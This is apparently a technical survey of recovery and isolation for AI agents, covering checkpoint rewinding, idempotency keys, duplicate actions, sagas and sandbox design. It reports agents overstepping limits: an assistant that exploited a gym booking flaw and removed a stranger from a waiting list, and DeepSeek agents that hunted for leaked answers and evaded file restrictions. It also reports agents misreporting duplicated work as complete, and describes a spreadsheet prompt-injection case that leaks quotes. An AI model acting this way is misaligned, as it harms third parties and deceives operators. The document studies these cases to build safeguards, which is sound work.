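Restoring the newest checkpoint after a crash can bring back rejected work. Zhang and Liu (2026) give an example in *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents*. An agent saves an approved version of a document as checkpoint A, then makes an experimental edit and saves it as checkpoint B. The edit fails a required check, and then a tool call fails. Restarting would discard the approved work in A, while restoring B would bring back the failed edit. The agent should resume from A, provided that the approval still applies.

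Zhang and Liu want the system to make this choice explicitly. For each checkpoint, it records which checks that exact version passed. After a failure, it selects a starting point and an action, such as retrying or making a new plan. If no combination is acceptable, it stops or asks a person. A combination might be unacceptable because, for example, an approval has expired, or because the failed call may already have changed an outside system and retrying could repeat the change.

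They compared their method with restoring the newest checkpoint. In four scripted cases where the newest version had been rejected, their method chose the right starting point every time, and restoring the newest checkpoint never did. The result was the same in all 20 cases with documents written by a model.

These scores follow from the design, since only one method looked at the approval records. The comparison shows that the software worked as intended but gives little evidence of how often the problem occurs. The final results are more informative. In all 24 cases, both methods ended with a document that passed its checks, because the agent repaired the bad version after restoring it. An operator who looked only at final results would not have known that the agent had resumed from rejected work.

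Whether this matters depends on how thorough the final check is. The checks on the model-written documents looked only for exact pieces of text, such as a citation, so a rejected draft might contain a second error that they missed, and that error could survive the repair. Starting from the approved version avoids this risk.

A further experiment tested whether the system would stop when it should. It used six groups of three cases. In each group, continuing was acceptable in one case, the evidence supporting the checkpoint had expired in another, and an outside action had an unknown result in the third. The system made the right decision in all 36 runs, continuing in 12 and refusing in 24. But Zhang and Liu gave it the rules and the facts. Anyone who deploys such a system has to write rules that cover real failures, which is probably harder.

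### Rewinding after a wrong decision

An agent can also return to an earlier point when nothing has crashed. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) saves the agent's context and its working files together each time the model makes a decision. When the agent concludes that it is stuck, it can ask for a list of earlier points, choose one and write a note to itself about what went wrong. AgentRewind restores the files and the conversation from that point, adds the note and lets the agent continue. It takes the earlier model replies and tool results from a log, so it doesn't repeat the earlier actions.

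In one of their examples, the agent had to repair a library for reading astronomical images and then produce a catalogue of image files, while leaving six deliberately damaged test files unchanged. With the wrong setting, the catalogue program overwrote the damaged files to repair them.

- An agent that carried on from this point made new damaged files, but they didn't match the originals. It met nine of the ten requirements.
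- An agent that started again recovered the originals but lost its finished repairs to the library. After 26 restarts, it met eight requirements.
- The agent with AgentRewind returned to the moment before it ran the catalogue program. It kept the repairs, recovered the files, used the right setting and met all ten.

The full benchmark, MettleBench, has 82 engineering tasks, each with 5 to 12 requirements that the agent can't see in advance. Each time the agent submits its work, an automatic checker reports the first requirement the work doesn't meet. A run fails if five submissions in a row miss the same requirement. The table shows the share of tasks completed, averaged over three runs.

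| After a rejected submission | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Continue from the current state | 62.2% | 33.7% |
| Continue, while another model blocks actions it judges unsafe | 34.1% | 36.2% |
| Start again with notes on earlier failures | 78.0% | 43.1% |
| AgentRewind | 87.8% | 51.2% |

With GPT-5.4 mini, the advantage of rewinding over starting again was not statistically significant, but the gain over continuing was clearer. In a separate test, Zhuang and colleagues gave 50 failed runs another chance from the same state. Four succeeded by continuing, and 15 did when the agent could rewind.

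Removing parts of the system showed why the files and the conversation have to be restored together. When GPT-5.4 returned to an earlier conversation but kept the later files, it completed only 43.9% of tasks, fewer than when it continued without going back. Its conversation history no longer matched its files, much like the Cursor agent whose machine had disappeared. When it restored the files but kept the later conversation, it completed 65.9%. Without the note about the failed attempt, it completed 51.2%, probably because it could repeat the same mistake.

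MettleBench favours rewinding in some ways. Its tasks include many ordinary operations that are hard to undo, such as overwriting a source file, although every task can be solved without rewinding. On the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0, which other researchers created, AgentRewind completed 83.1%, compared with 78.7% for continuing, a gain of only about four tasks. The experiments set no limit on time or model usage, so they don't show whether rewinding is worth the time and usage it requires.

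A more basic limitation is that the checker flagged the agent's errors, and hosted agents often have no such checker. In most of the failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, the record contained evidence of the error but no agent acted on it. A rewind tool would not have helped those agents unless something had prompted them to use it.

AgentRewind restores only the files in the agent's working folder. Running programs stay as they are and may still hold data from the abandoned attempt. Crab can restore programs too, and Wu and colleagues estimated how much time an agent would save if it could request rewinds itself. In one run, Claude spent about three minutes trying to stop a program that would not close. Replacing all the clean-up work in that run with one-second rewinds would have cut the total time from 434 to 307 seconds. In another run, which involved only files, the saving was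 3%. Both savings are calculated from recorded runs in which the agent did not have the tool.

Rewinding must not erase the record of what the agent did. Zhang and Liu keep their list of attempted actions outside the state that a rewind restores, and Zhuang and colleagues start a new log file for each new attempt. Without such a record, an agent that orders stock could rewind past an order and place it again.

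## Keeping actions on outside systems correct

If Stock Replenisher, the parts-ordering agent, rolls back to its state before it placed an order, the supplier still has that order. The factory may then get its parts once, twice or not at all, depending on how the agent and the supplier's system handle the next request.

### When the reply gets lost

Suppose the agent sends supplier B the $4,200 order and the connection drops before a reply arrives. The order may never have reached the supplier, the supplier's system may still be processing it, or the supplier may have accepted it and only the reply was lost. The agent gets the same error in every case.

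The simplest response is a blind retry, in which the agent sends the order again without checking anything. A retry with an idempotency key is safer. Before the first attempt, the harness assigns the order a key, such as "PO-7731", and sends it with the request. The supplier's system stores the key with the result. If another request arrives with the same key, the system returns the original order number instead of creating another order. The payments company Stripe handles repeated charges this way, and it rejects a reused key if the charge details have changed.

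Many systems don't accept keys. In that case, the agent can try reconciliation, which means checking the supplier's list of orders and resending only if the order isn't there.

| What happened to the first request | Blind retry | Retry with the same key | Check the list, resend if absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| It never arrived | One order | One order | One order |
| The supplier accepted it, but the reply got lost | Two orders | One order | One order |
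| The supplier was still processing it | Two orders | One order | Two orders |

In the last row, the agent checks before the first order goes through, finds nothing and sends a second one. A network can also deliver one request twice and return a normal reply. The agent then has no reason to check, and only a key on the original request prevents a duplicate order.

### What current models do after an error

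*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested nine recent models on simulated services such as billing, email and software deployment. It made chosen requests fail in specific ways and graded 25,930 runs against a hidden record of every action that took effect.

When a reply was lost, the six strongest models usually checked before acting and repeated the action in only 0.5% of runs, compared with 18% for two weaker models. But when the first request was still in progress, they repeated the action in 56% of runs, with rates ranging from 25% for GPT-6 Astra to 72% for Grok 4.7. When the network delivered a request twice, the rate was 74%, with almost no difference between models.

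Some agents waited before resending a request that was still in progress, but all 123 that waited at least a minute created a duplicate. Nearly all of them were using a service whose listings lag behind, and they waited for the length of that lag after the error. The request went through later than the error, so it still wasn't visible when they checked.

Agents did better when they had no way to check whether an action had gone through. The strongest models duplicated 13% of these actions, compared with about 30% of the actions they could look up but not repeat safely. When they couldn't look up an action, they usually asked the simulated human operator, who knew the answer.

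Li proves that more careful checking can't always prevent duplicate actions. Suppose an agent always finishes its task within time T when the first request never arrives. To do that, it must resend the request before T. Now suppose the first request does arrive but takes longer than T to go through. Until it resends, the agent has the same information in both cases, so it resends here too, and the action happens twice.

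To avoid this problem, an agent must know the longest time a request can stay in progress and wait that long before checking the outcome. The table shows how often agents performed every action exactly once under different waiting rules, both when a slow request always took 90 seconds and when it took anywhere from 40 seconds to two hours.

| Rule | Always 90 seconds | 40 seconds to 2 hours | Average task time with variable delays |
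|---|---|---|---|
| Agent decides for itself | 39% | 34% | 2.8 minutes |
| Wait 1 minute, then check | 43% | 42% | 2.9 minutes |
| Wait 5 minutes, then check | 99% | 67% | 6.1 minutes |
| Wait 1 hour, then check | Not tested | 84% | 49.9 minutes |
| Every service accepts keys, and software attaches them | 93% | 94% | 1.5 minutes |

Waiting is a better option for the stock-ordering agent than these times suggest, because an hour's delay matters little in a three-week order. If the supplier promises to accept or drop every order within a day, the agent can wait a day and then check whether the order was accepted. But few services document such a limit, and without one, even a long wait lowers the risk without removing it.

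Keys reduced duplicates even when agents were free to omit them. When every service accepted a key, agents attached one in 98% of runs, and the overall duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. Each remaining duplicate came from an agent that had left the key off its first attempt or changed it on the retry.

Automatic retries can repeat an action even when the model itself avoids repeating it. When Li added a layer that automatically retried timeouts, as many standard client libraries do, the share of runs in which every action was done exactly once fell from 72% to 50%. Durable execution also repeats unfinished steps, so developers should turn off automatic retries for any action whose receiving system can't detect a repeat.

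In 90% of the runs that produced a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed. Operators therefore can't rely on the agent's report to find double orders and have to compare the supplier's records with what the company meant to buy.

Li caused the faults deliberately, so the rates don't show how often duplicates occur in practice. The instructions also told agents to do everything exactly once. Without that instruction, the weaker and faster models repeated more actions, while the strongest did about as well as they had with it.

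### Why a restored agent can miss its own key

An idempotency key works only if the retry carries the same key. After a restore, the model may generate the request again, with small differences that matter to the receiving system.

*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send Bob $500. The agent makes up a reference number, and the bank transfers the money. The agent then crashes, and its software restores it to a checkpoint from before the transfer. The agent sends the money again under a new reference number. The bank's duplicate check finds no match, so Bob gets $1,000.

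In a test with Claude Code, the Qwen3-32B model and a simulated bank, all 10 restores led to a duplicate transaction, while none of the 10 runs without a restore did. Setting the model to its least random mode doesn't reliably prevent duplicates, because small rounding differences in the processors can still change the text it generates.

Zheng and colleagues also looked at 12 agent products and found user or developer reports of related faults in all of them, such as tools that ran twice after a pause. None of the products guaranteed that an outside action would happen only once. The fault is also a security problem, because anyone who can crash an agent at the right moment could profit from the repeated action.

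A restored agent may also reuse a one-time approval because it has no record of having used it. The service that accepts approvals therefore has to keep its own list of used ones. In the tests, a service with such a list rejected every reuse, while one without it accepted both attempts.

The proposed remedy is a relay between the agent and its tools that logs every irreversible action. After a restore, a small language model compares each new request with the log:

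- If the request means the same as an earlier one, the relay returns the earlier result and sends nothing.
- If the amount or the recipient differs, the relay blocks the request, shows the agent the earlier one and makes it declare a new branch before it can continue.
- If the request depends on an approval the agent has already used, the relay tells the agent so first.

Zheng and colleagues haven't built this relay, and its model could misjudge a request or be misled by a deceptive one. Their experiment was also small, but the mechanism behind the duplicates is simple enough that it probably occurs in other models.

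Durable execution avoids part of the problem. If the session log already contains the model's decision to order, including the reference number, replay returns the same text and the retry uses the same reference number. The problem remains when the agent goes back to a point before the decision, either by rewinding or by restoring an early checkpoint.

### Who should choose the key

The key can come from the model, from the content of the request or from the harness. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) provides evidence on the first two sources from agents that write short programs to use shopping, email and payment apps in a simulated environment. If a program adds a product to a basket, creates an address and then fails to place the order, the first two actions are not undone. The agent gets an error, rewrites the program and runs the new version.

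They sampled 200 such failures. In 143 of them, database records confirmed that some actions had taken effect, and the researchers could judge what followed. The agent's attempt to recover did harm in 30 of those 143 cases. Weighted to match the full collection, that is about one in four, with a 95% confidence interval from 16% to 34%. Of the 30 harmful recoveries, 20 repeated an action, four deleted something the user already had, and six did something new and wrong, such as ordering the wrong product. No agent had repaired the damage by the end of its run.

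Trofimov and Novikov then replayed 17 failures with a small model, gpt-oss-20b, and asked it to label its actions with keys. Six recoveries caused harm without any keys, five when the software blocked repeated keys, and seven when it also rejected every action without a key. The model kept generating new keys for the same operation.

The stronger models Li tested did much better, keeping an existing key in 432 retries and changing it in two. However, their first attempt was still in the conversation, whereas an agent that has gone back to an earlier checkpoint no longer has that record.

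Content seems a more dependable source. Mansoor, Phadke and Rana compute the key in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) as

k = hash(agent_id, action_type, payload, timestamp_bucket)

A hash turns its input into a short fingerprint, which is always the same for identical input. The payload is the content of the request. The time bucket, such as the current hour, lets the agent place an identical order later without the supplier treating it as a repeat. But the fingerprint changes if the model rewords a delivery note when retrying, or if the first attempt goes out at 10:59 and the retry at 11:01.

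Trofimov and Novikov checked how a key based only on content would have performed in their 30 harmful recoveries. The key would have matched every harmful action in 14 to 18 of them, depending on how strictly requests were compared. It would not have fully covered any of the six recoveries in which the agent did something new and wrong. In 30 runs, it would also have matched actions that the task needed, such as putting a product back in a basket that the agent had just emptied.

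These results come mostly from one shopping app, and gpt-oss-20b accounts for more than half the confirmed cases, so the one-in-four rate may not apply to newer models. The problem with content keys doesn't depend on the model, because a factory may well need two identical orders in a month.

The harness is therefore the best place to create the key. For the stock order, it could build the key from the run's identifier, write it to the log before the first attempt and attach it to every attempt, replacing any key the model supplies. This is easy when each run places a single order. A general shopping assistant needs a rule for deciding whether a new request is a retry or a second purchase, and may have to ask the user when this is unclear.

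### Why a key is not enough

A key stops the supplier from creating a second order, but a restarted agent may still not know whether the first one exists. Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, built an agent runtime that handles the two problems separately. For each action, the full version does the following:

1. It checks that the action has valid permission.
2. It reserves the action in a ledger on disk and marks it as in progress.
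3. It sends the request with a key computed from the action's identifier and content.
4. It saves evidence of the result, with a seal that reveals later changes.
5. It marks the action as complete.

After a crash, the runtime looks for saved evidence of any action still in progress. If there is none, it queries the outside system to check whether the action took effect. If the query can't determine this, the action stays unresolved.

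Xu injected ten classes of fault:

- Before the action: invalid permission, a crash just after the ledger reserves the action, and a crash just before the action takes effect.
- Around the action: a lost or delayed reply, a crash before the ledger marks the action as complete, and a second delivery of the same request.
- While saving the result: a failure to save the evidence and a failure to update the ledger.
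- At other times: a pause or forced stop, and tampering with the evidence.

Xu compared the full runtime with three simpler versions. The most basic carries out actions even without valid permission and keeps no lasting record. The next adds a permission check, and the third also stores permissions and an ordinary log on disk. Three further versions each remove one part of the full runtime: the ledger, reconciliation or the seals.

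The trials used 96 saved model responses rather than a live model. The outside system was a small database where the agent could add an alert, update a support ticket or move a case from one state to the next. Xu ran 7,513 trials each on Windows and Linux. The table shows the counts for one platform, and they were identical on both.

| Result | Full version | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Actions carried out without valid permission | 0 of 100 | Most basic version: 100 of 100 |
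| Actions that took effect more than once | 0 of 200 | Each simpler version: 117 of 200 |
| Orphaned effects | 0 of 170 | Without the ledger: 170 of 170 |
| Successful recoveries | 300 of 300 | Without the ledger: 200 of 300 |
| Unclear outcome after a crash | 0 of 100 | Without reconciliation: 100 of 100 |
| Tampering detected | 89 of 89 | Without the seals: 0 of 89 |

An orphaned effect is a change that exists in the outside system but has no finished entry in the runtime's ledger. A runtime without a ledger can't have such an entry, so the 170 orphans partly follow from the definition. The drop in recoveries from 300 to 200 is better evidence that the ledger matters. But Xu removed four related functions together, so the test can't show which of them caused the drop. The version without the ledger never repeated an action, because the outside system still recognised the keys.

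The version without reconciliation didn't repeat actions either, but after a crash it could never determine whether the action had happened. This is partly because Xu's runtime reports an unfinished action as uncertain instead of resending it. If a supplier returns the original result for a repeated key, resending the action would have resolved the uncertainty, so reconciliation matters most when the supplier doesn't accept keys.

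Attaching a condition to an action can also prevent repeats. In later trials with lost and delayed replies, the simpler versions duplicated every alert and ticket update but never moved a case forward twice. The database accepted a request to move a case forward only if the case was still in its earlier state, so it rejected the second request.

The safeguards slow the runtime down. On Linux, the version with only a permission check completed 319 operations a second, about the same as the most basic version. Storing permissions and a log on disk roughly halved that, to 163. The full version completed 42, about one-seventh of the basic rate. The slowdown wouldn't matter for an agent that places one order in three weeks, but a service that runs thousands of agents on shared machines would have to pay for extra capacity.

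Strict record-keeping can also leave work unfinished. When Xu made it impossible to save evidence properly, the full version left 75 of 100 actions unresolved because it does not mark anything complete without evidence. This rule is reasonable for payments but probably too strict for routine notes on a support ticket.

All the trials ran on a single host, so they left out many of the hardest failures. Two machines might both try to recover the same order, much as several processes used one approval in Khan's LangGraph test. A network fault might cut the runtime off from its ledger while the supplier remains reachable. The study also can't show how a real supplier's system behaves in an outage, or what happens if the supplier ignores the key. The matching results on Windows and Linux show that one program behaves consistently on the same inputs, but they are little evidence of how other runtimes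 would behave.

### Compensation and sagas

Keys and ledgers help an agent carry out each decision exactly once. If the decision was wrong or a later step fails, the agent may need to offset a completed action, which is called compensation. Typical examples are a refund, a cancellation or a correcting entry in the accounts.

A saga extends the idea to a sequence of steps. Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described it in 1987 for long-running database work. The developer splits the job into steps and pairs each with a compensating action. If a step fails, the software runs the compensations for the completed steps in reverse order. Suppose the stock-ordering agent reserves $4,200 of the budget and orders the parts, but then can't book a lorry because none is available. The software cancels the order and then releases the money.

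Offsetting an action doesn't return the world to its earlier state. If an agent cancels an order, the supplier may charge a cancellation fee, and another department may have already postponed a purchase because the budget looked smaller. Li counts a refunded double charge as a duplicate because the customer still paid twice for a while. It therefore makes sense to put the steps that are hardest to offset last. If the agent checks that a lorry is available before it orders, it may have nothing to cancel.

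A compensation is itself an outside action, so its reply can get lost too. A refund needs its own key and ledger entry, or the agent may pay it twice. The agent also has to know which of its actions took effect, because otherwise the clean-up can do more damage than the original fault. In three of the recoveries that Trofimov and Novikov judged harmful, the agent emptied a shopping basket that the user had filled before the run began.

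### One transaction across several systems

A database can group several changes into a transaction, so that either all of them take effect or none do. An agent usually works across several systems that share no such mechanism. *Tracking State Footprints* (Mraz, Şerban and colleagues, 2027) proposes that the software coordinating the agents should provide one.

The approach starts with a task's footprint, which is everything the task reads and writes. This includes the agent's own context and files, the coordinating software's plans, and outside systems such as databases and web services. Each task gets a transaction identifier, which is attached to every call it makes. To abort a task, the coordinating software finds everything written under that identifier and restores an earlier version where one exists. Where none exists, it uses compensation. Tasks whose footprints don't overlap with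 the aborted task's footprint keep running.

Footprints catch a kind of error that keys miss. Suppose two copies of the stock-ordering agent both see that a part is running low, and each orders more. Each order has its own valid key and goes through exactly once, so the factory ends up with twice the parts it needs. The software can prevent this only if it can detect that both agents read the same stock level and that one agent's order made the other agent's reading out of date.

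Mraz and colleagues tested the effect of such hidden dependencies with Claude models on four coding tasks. In one task, agents had to remove an outdated setting from a large web framework. Running the agents in parallel with only the order of tasks fixed cut the time by about 40% but produced faulty code. A revised plan that also took into account what each agent read and wrote produced correct code and was still 1.23 times as fast as doing everything in sequence. The results are averages over five runs, and all the work was in code repositories, where earlier versions are easy to restore.

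Most outside systems aren't like that, so the full proposal depends on their owners. Mraz and colleagues want such systems to offer five functions:

| Function | What it could do for the stock order |
|---|---|
| Accept a transaction identifier and undo everything done under it | The supplier cancels the order and its delivery booking together |
| Make changes provisional until the agent confirms them, or allow compensation | The supplier holds the parts for three days while the manager decides |
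| Make a change depend on what the agent read earlier | The order goes through only if the price is still $4,200 |
| State whether each operation is read-only, repeatable or reversible, and how to reverse it | The harness knows before ordering how to cancel |
| Offer cheap private copies of the data | Agents try out alternative plans without affecting one another |

The provisional hold, which engineers call try-confirm-cancel, suits an agent that waits for people. If the manager never answers, the hold expires and nobody has to cancel anything. But the supplier has to keep parts aside for buyers who may never confirm, and Mraz and colleagues leave open how long a provisional change should last. The price condition would also solve the problem of an agent resuming with an old quote.

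None of this exists as a general standard. The Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting agents to tools, already lets developers label their tools as read-only or repeatable, which covers a small part of the fourth function. For now, an agent dealing with ordinary suppliers has to use keys where they exist, rely on reconciliation where they don't, and accept the supplier's cancellation terms.

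### An action the agent could not undo

In August 2026, an Australian man identified only as Andrew told ABC News about a personal assistant he had asked to book gym classes. The assistant was built on OpenClaw, a popular agent program. According to Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout*, the agent found a flaw in the booking software and reserved classes months ahead. When Andrew then asked whether it could move him up a waiting list, it removed the person in first place, which moved him from fourth to third. The agent reported that it had "tested" the method and that the change "actually went through".

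Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) describes an agent that cancelled another customer's reservation, which the booking system had no safeguard to prevent. When Andrew, the agent's user, told it to put the customer back, it found no way to undo the cancellation and replied, "Bad news – I can't add them back".

The story rests largely on Andrew's account. Information Age notes that he works for a company that sells AI products, and many readers were sceptical. The Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cyber-security agency, took the report seriously enough to issue a notice the next day. The notice (ASD, 2026) repeats that the agent could not reverse its action and advises individuals to use such agents only for low-risk tasks.

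If the account is accurate, better retries would not have helped, because the request went through once and the reply arrived. A ledger would have recorded the removal as a success. The agent also could not undo the removal, since it had no authority over the other customer's place in the queue. Gym staff could presumably have restored it, so whether an action is reversible depends partly on who is trying to reverse it. Before allowing an action, a harness should therefore check that the agent has permission to reverse it. It should also run experiments on a copy of the system, because a test on the live waiting list affects a real person.

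Some actions can't be undone, such as revealing a confidential price to a supplier or deleting files that have no backup. A short delay helps with some of these. If the harness holds outgoing emails for ten minutes, the agent or its owner can still stop one. Where a delay isn't practical, the remaining choices are to require a person's approval or to deny the agent permission altogether.

### Matching the safeguard to the action

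An action can appear in more than one row of the table. For example, an order to a supplier that accepts keys is safe to retry, and the agent may also be able to cancel it, so the order needs both safeguards.

| Type of action | Examples | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatable as it is | Reading a stock level, setting a delivery date to 14 May | Automatic retries, and a check that nobody else has changed the value since |
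| Repeatable with a key | Placing an order, charging a card | A key from the harness, stored before the first attempt and reused on every retry |
| Not repeatable, but possible to look up | Opening a ticket in a system without keys | No automatic retries, and a check after the longest time a request can take |
| Reversible | Editing a file with saved versions, placing a provisional hold | A saved earlier version or an expiry date, and permission to restore or release |
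| Possible to compensate | A paid order, a wrong entry in the accounts | A ledger of completed actions, a tested compensation with its own key, and a spending limit |
| None of these | Disclosing a secret, deleting the only copy, removing a stranger from a waiting list | A delay where possible, a person's approval, or no permission at all |

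## Isolating agents from each other and from everything else

Keys, ledgers and approvals protect only the actions that pass through the harness. A program in the sandbox can open files and network connections without going through the harness. If Stock Replenisher, the parts-ordering agent, writes a script to compare quotes, the sandbox's limits determine what that script can reach.

### What a sandbox has to contain

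The model writes some of the code that runs in a sandbox, usually without anyone reading it first. Other code comes from outside. The quote script may need a package from a public library, and installing a package can run its author's code. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) therefore assumes that an attacker may have influenced any command, package or file the agent handles.

Agents also do damage by mistake. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the platform on which the Chinese AI company DeepSeek trains and tests its agents. One agent searched every file on its system, and reading one special file crashed the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls memory, files and hardware. Another agent, during a security exercise, ran its attack commands in its own container instead of on the target machine and also crashed the kernel. A third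 started a command that prints output forever, and the platform stored tens of gigabytes of it.

None of those agents was trying to cause harm, but others tried to get around the rules. Some searched the platform's files for leaked answers to their tasks. After DeepSeek restricted access to those files, an agent trying to evade the restriction corrupted a filesystem and forced it to shut down. A sandbox must therefore limit memory, processor time and storage as well as access.

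### How much agents share

Programs get files, memory and network connections by making requests, called system calls, to the kernel. A bug in the kernel can let a program take over the machine, so the main difference between kinds of sandbox is which kernel the agent's code can reach.

| Type of sandbox | What agents on one machine share | What a flaw in the shared part could expose |
|---|---|---|
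| Restricted process | The kernel and much of the machine's other software | The whole machine |
| Container | The kernel | Every container on the machine, and the machine itself |
| gVisor | The kernel, behind a substitute kernel | The same, but an attacker normally has to get through the substitute first |
| MicroVM | The hardware and the software that runs the virtual machines | Every microVM on the machine |

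A restricted process is an ordinary program, but the kernel refuses some of its requests. Wang and Zheng's tool, Sandlock, limits which folders a program can open, which addresses it can contact and which system calls it can make. On their workstation, Sandlock added about 5 milliseconds to the startup time of a small program. Docker, a container system, took about 44 times as long as Sandlock to run the same program. A database ran at full speed under Sandlock but at only 76% of that speed under Docker. Wang and Zheng don't claim that Sandlock protects against flaws in the kernel, and they recommend microVMs where hostile customers may share a machine.

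A container has its own view of the files, programs and network, so from the inside it looks like a separate computer. *Decomposing Docker Container Startup Performance* (Khan, 2026) measured start-up times of 554 to 568 milliseconds on a cloud machine with solid-state storage, and more than 1,150 milliseconds with a hard disk. Creating the separate views took about 8 milliseconds. Nearly all the delay came from Docker's other work and from storage, so removing the isolation would barely speed up start-up.

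### Adding a second kernel

gVisor, which Google developed, is a substitute kernel that runs as an ordinary program. It intercepts the agent's system calls and handles them itself, so the agent's code has much less direct contact with the real kernel. The interception takes time. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a healthcare deployment, puts the cost at 2 to 5 milliseconds per new network connection and 20% to 40% on reading files in sequence. The agents there waited 500 to 3,000 milliseconds for each model reply, so the overhead made little difference to them.

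A substitute kernel can also behave differently from the real one and break programs. In *Scaling Agentic-RL Sandboxes to the Millions with gVisor at Tencent* (Tan, Liu and Chen, 2026), engineers ran 74,379 coding test cases both in gVisor and in ordinary containers. At first, 85.18% passed in gVisor and 86.78% in containers. gVisor's pass rate rose to 86.91% after the engineers fixed the faults they found, including one that made an idle terminal program use almost a whole processor core. The final figure comes from the same cases that guided the fixes, so unfamiliar software could still reveal other incompatibilities.

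A microVM has its own kernel and runs on virtual hardware. *SideKernel* (2026) explains that an attacker would have to escape the virtual machine monitor, the program that runs the microVM, to reach the host. Amazon uses a small monitor called Firecracker for two of its cloud services, and the sandbox companies E2B and Vercel also use it. Kata Containers places each container inside a lightweight virtual machine, so companies can keep using their container tools.

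*Nanvix* (2026), which presents a competing system, compared several existing systems on a single server. It measured start-up time from a request until a small web program had started and replied.

| System | Median start-up | 99% of starts were faster than | Median reply time once running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary process | 3 ms | 19 ms | 0.12 ms |
| gVisor | 161 ms | 1,186 ms | 0.39 ms |
| Firecracker, full boot | 1,055 ms | 1,098 ms | 0.24 ms |
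| Firecracker, from a snapshot | 69 ms | 84 ms | Not listed separately |

A microVM restored from a snapshot started faster than gVisor, and gVisor's slowest starts took as long as a full boot. *Tracekit Box* (2026), which uses one Firecracker microVM per job, reports boot times in the low hundreds of milliseconds. Its times probably differ from those in *Nanvix* partly because *Nanvix* also counts network setup and the first reply.

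MicroVMs can slow down some programs even after startup. Wu, Gu and colleagues (2026) found in *ParaCell* that Kata-style containers ran certain memory-heavy programs up to 50% slower than the alternatives. In *Shielded but Lightweight* (2026), Kata had the lowest web-server throughput of the container systems compared for almost all file sizes.

The slowdown gets worse when a company runs microVMs inside a rented virtual machine, because the outer monitor has to help with many of the inner machine's operations. Wu, Gu and colleagues cite earlier work in which this nesting more than doubled container start-up time. Tencent chose gVisor partly because it runs well in ordinary rented virtual machines, whereas microVMs would have required whole physical servers.

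Stronger isolation may add little to the total time of an agent task. *Airlock* (2026) tested a system that adds stronger isolation to the agent program OpenClaw. Local work took 33% longer per task, rising from 15.5 to 20.7 seconds, but total time rose by only 7%, from 85.7 to 91.4 seconds, because model calls took up over 70% of the total. Startup can take a larger share of the time in very short jobs. In several small cloud programs tested in *Performance Study of Serverless Workloads in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026), starting the container took about 65% of the total time.

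### Does every session need its own kernel?

Cognition argues that agents need separate virtual machines because they write their own code and probe their surroundings unpredictably, which makes an escape through a shared kernel a real threat. After such an escape, one compromised session could reach the files, credentials and network connections of every other container on the machine. A separate virtual machine also lets an agent use a full browser and desktop programs. *Tide* (2026), a study of memory use in agent microVMs, adds that hosted platforms put many customers' agents on one machine and so need a stronger boundary than containers offer.

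Cognition calls this approach the industry consensus for untrusted code, but two very large deployments don't follow it. Tencent runs millions of gVisor sandboxes a day. DeepSeek uses containers for most software engineering and general tool use, and keeps microVMs for work such as security exercises and operating a desktop.

The main attraction of containers is their lower cost. DeepSeek has run at least 3,200 containers or 800 microVMs on a single server without problems. If the servers cost the same, a microVM costs about four times as much as a container. A server can hold this many because agents spend much of their time waiting for the model. About 90% of DeepSeek's sandboxes used, on average, no more than 5% of the processor capacity they had requested.

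Tencent and DeepSeek, however, use these sandboxes to train and test their own models, so an agent that read another agent's files might spoil a training result but wouldn't reveal one customer's secrets to another. DeepSeek still runs its containers inside larger virtual machines, so that a kernel crash in a container won't necessarily bring down the physical server. A hosted service could use a similar arrangement, with one virtual machine per customer and a container for each of that customer's agents.

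How much isolation an agent needs depends on who else uses the server and what the agent handles. If the factory runs the stock-ordering agent on its own servers, a container is probably enough for a script that compares three quotes. On a provider's shared server, the same script should run inside gVisor or a microVM, because the other agents belong to strangers. An agent that tests malicious software needs a microVM in either place.

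### Why a strong sandbox needs a closed network

Suppose a supplier's spreadsheet contains hidden instructions to upload the competing quotes to a website. The agent follows them with an ordinary upload command, which leaks the confidential prices without the agent escaping the microVM it runs in. In *The Ten-Millisecond Agent*, Huici calls isolating the computing "only half the security story". Huici co-founded Unikraft, which sells both microVM hosting and a network filter, but the example doesn't depend on either product.

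The usual protection is to block all outbound connections except those to destinations on an allow list. DeepSeek gives each sandbox its own list, which the platform can change as the task moves to a new stage. For example, a task might be able to reach the main Python package repository but not the JavaScript one.

A list of permitted network addresses and ports is necessary but not sufficient, according to Wang and Zheng, because an attacker's service may be reachable through the same address as a permitted one. A more precise filter also checks the website's name, the page and the type of request, so it can let an agent read from a site but not upload to it. To do this for encrypted traffic, the sandbox must accept a certificate that lets the filter decrypt it. Sandlock's check of each message's destination added about 35 microseconds, which is negligible compared with the time a model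 call takes.

A permitted service may also allow more than the operator intended. DeepSeek's agents used package services to look for existing code that did what they had been asked to implement. Before permitting a service, an operator should find out what else it offers and whether other agents can read what an agent stores there.

Often the sandbox needs no network access. In the stock order, tools outside the sandbox send the emails and collect the prices, so the script needs only a file containing the quotes. Wang and Zheng suggest dividing other tasks similarly, so that the stage that reads untrusted material has no network access and the stage with network access never receives that material. This limits what a hijacked stage can do, but its output can still mislead the next one.

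Companies can also keep the sandbox inside their own network. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* describes an option in which the agent loop stays on Anthropic's servers while tools run on machines the customer controls. The customer's existing network rules and logs then cover the agent's code, but the customer, or a sandbox company it hires, becomes responsible for isolating that code. Any tool result the model needs still has to leave the customer's network.

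### Separating customers and agents in one fleet

Boundaries between customers keep their data apart, but agents that belong to the same customer also need boundaries, because otherwise a mistake by one agent or a successful attack on it can spread to the rest. *Multi-Agent gVisor Isolation (MAGI)* (Perot and Chen, 2026) gives three agents separate gVisor sandboxes and separate sets of tools. The agents can still cooperate through a channel their owner chose, a chat server that runs in its own sandbox.

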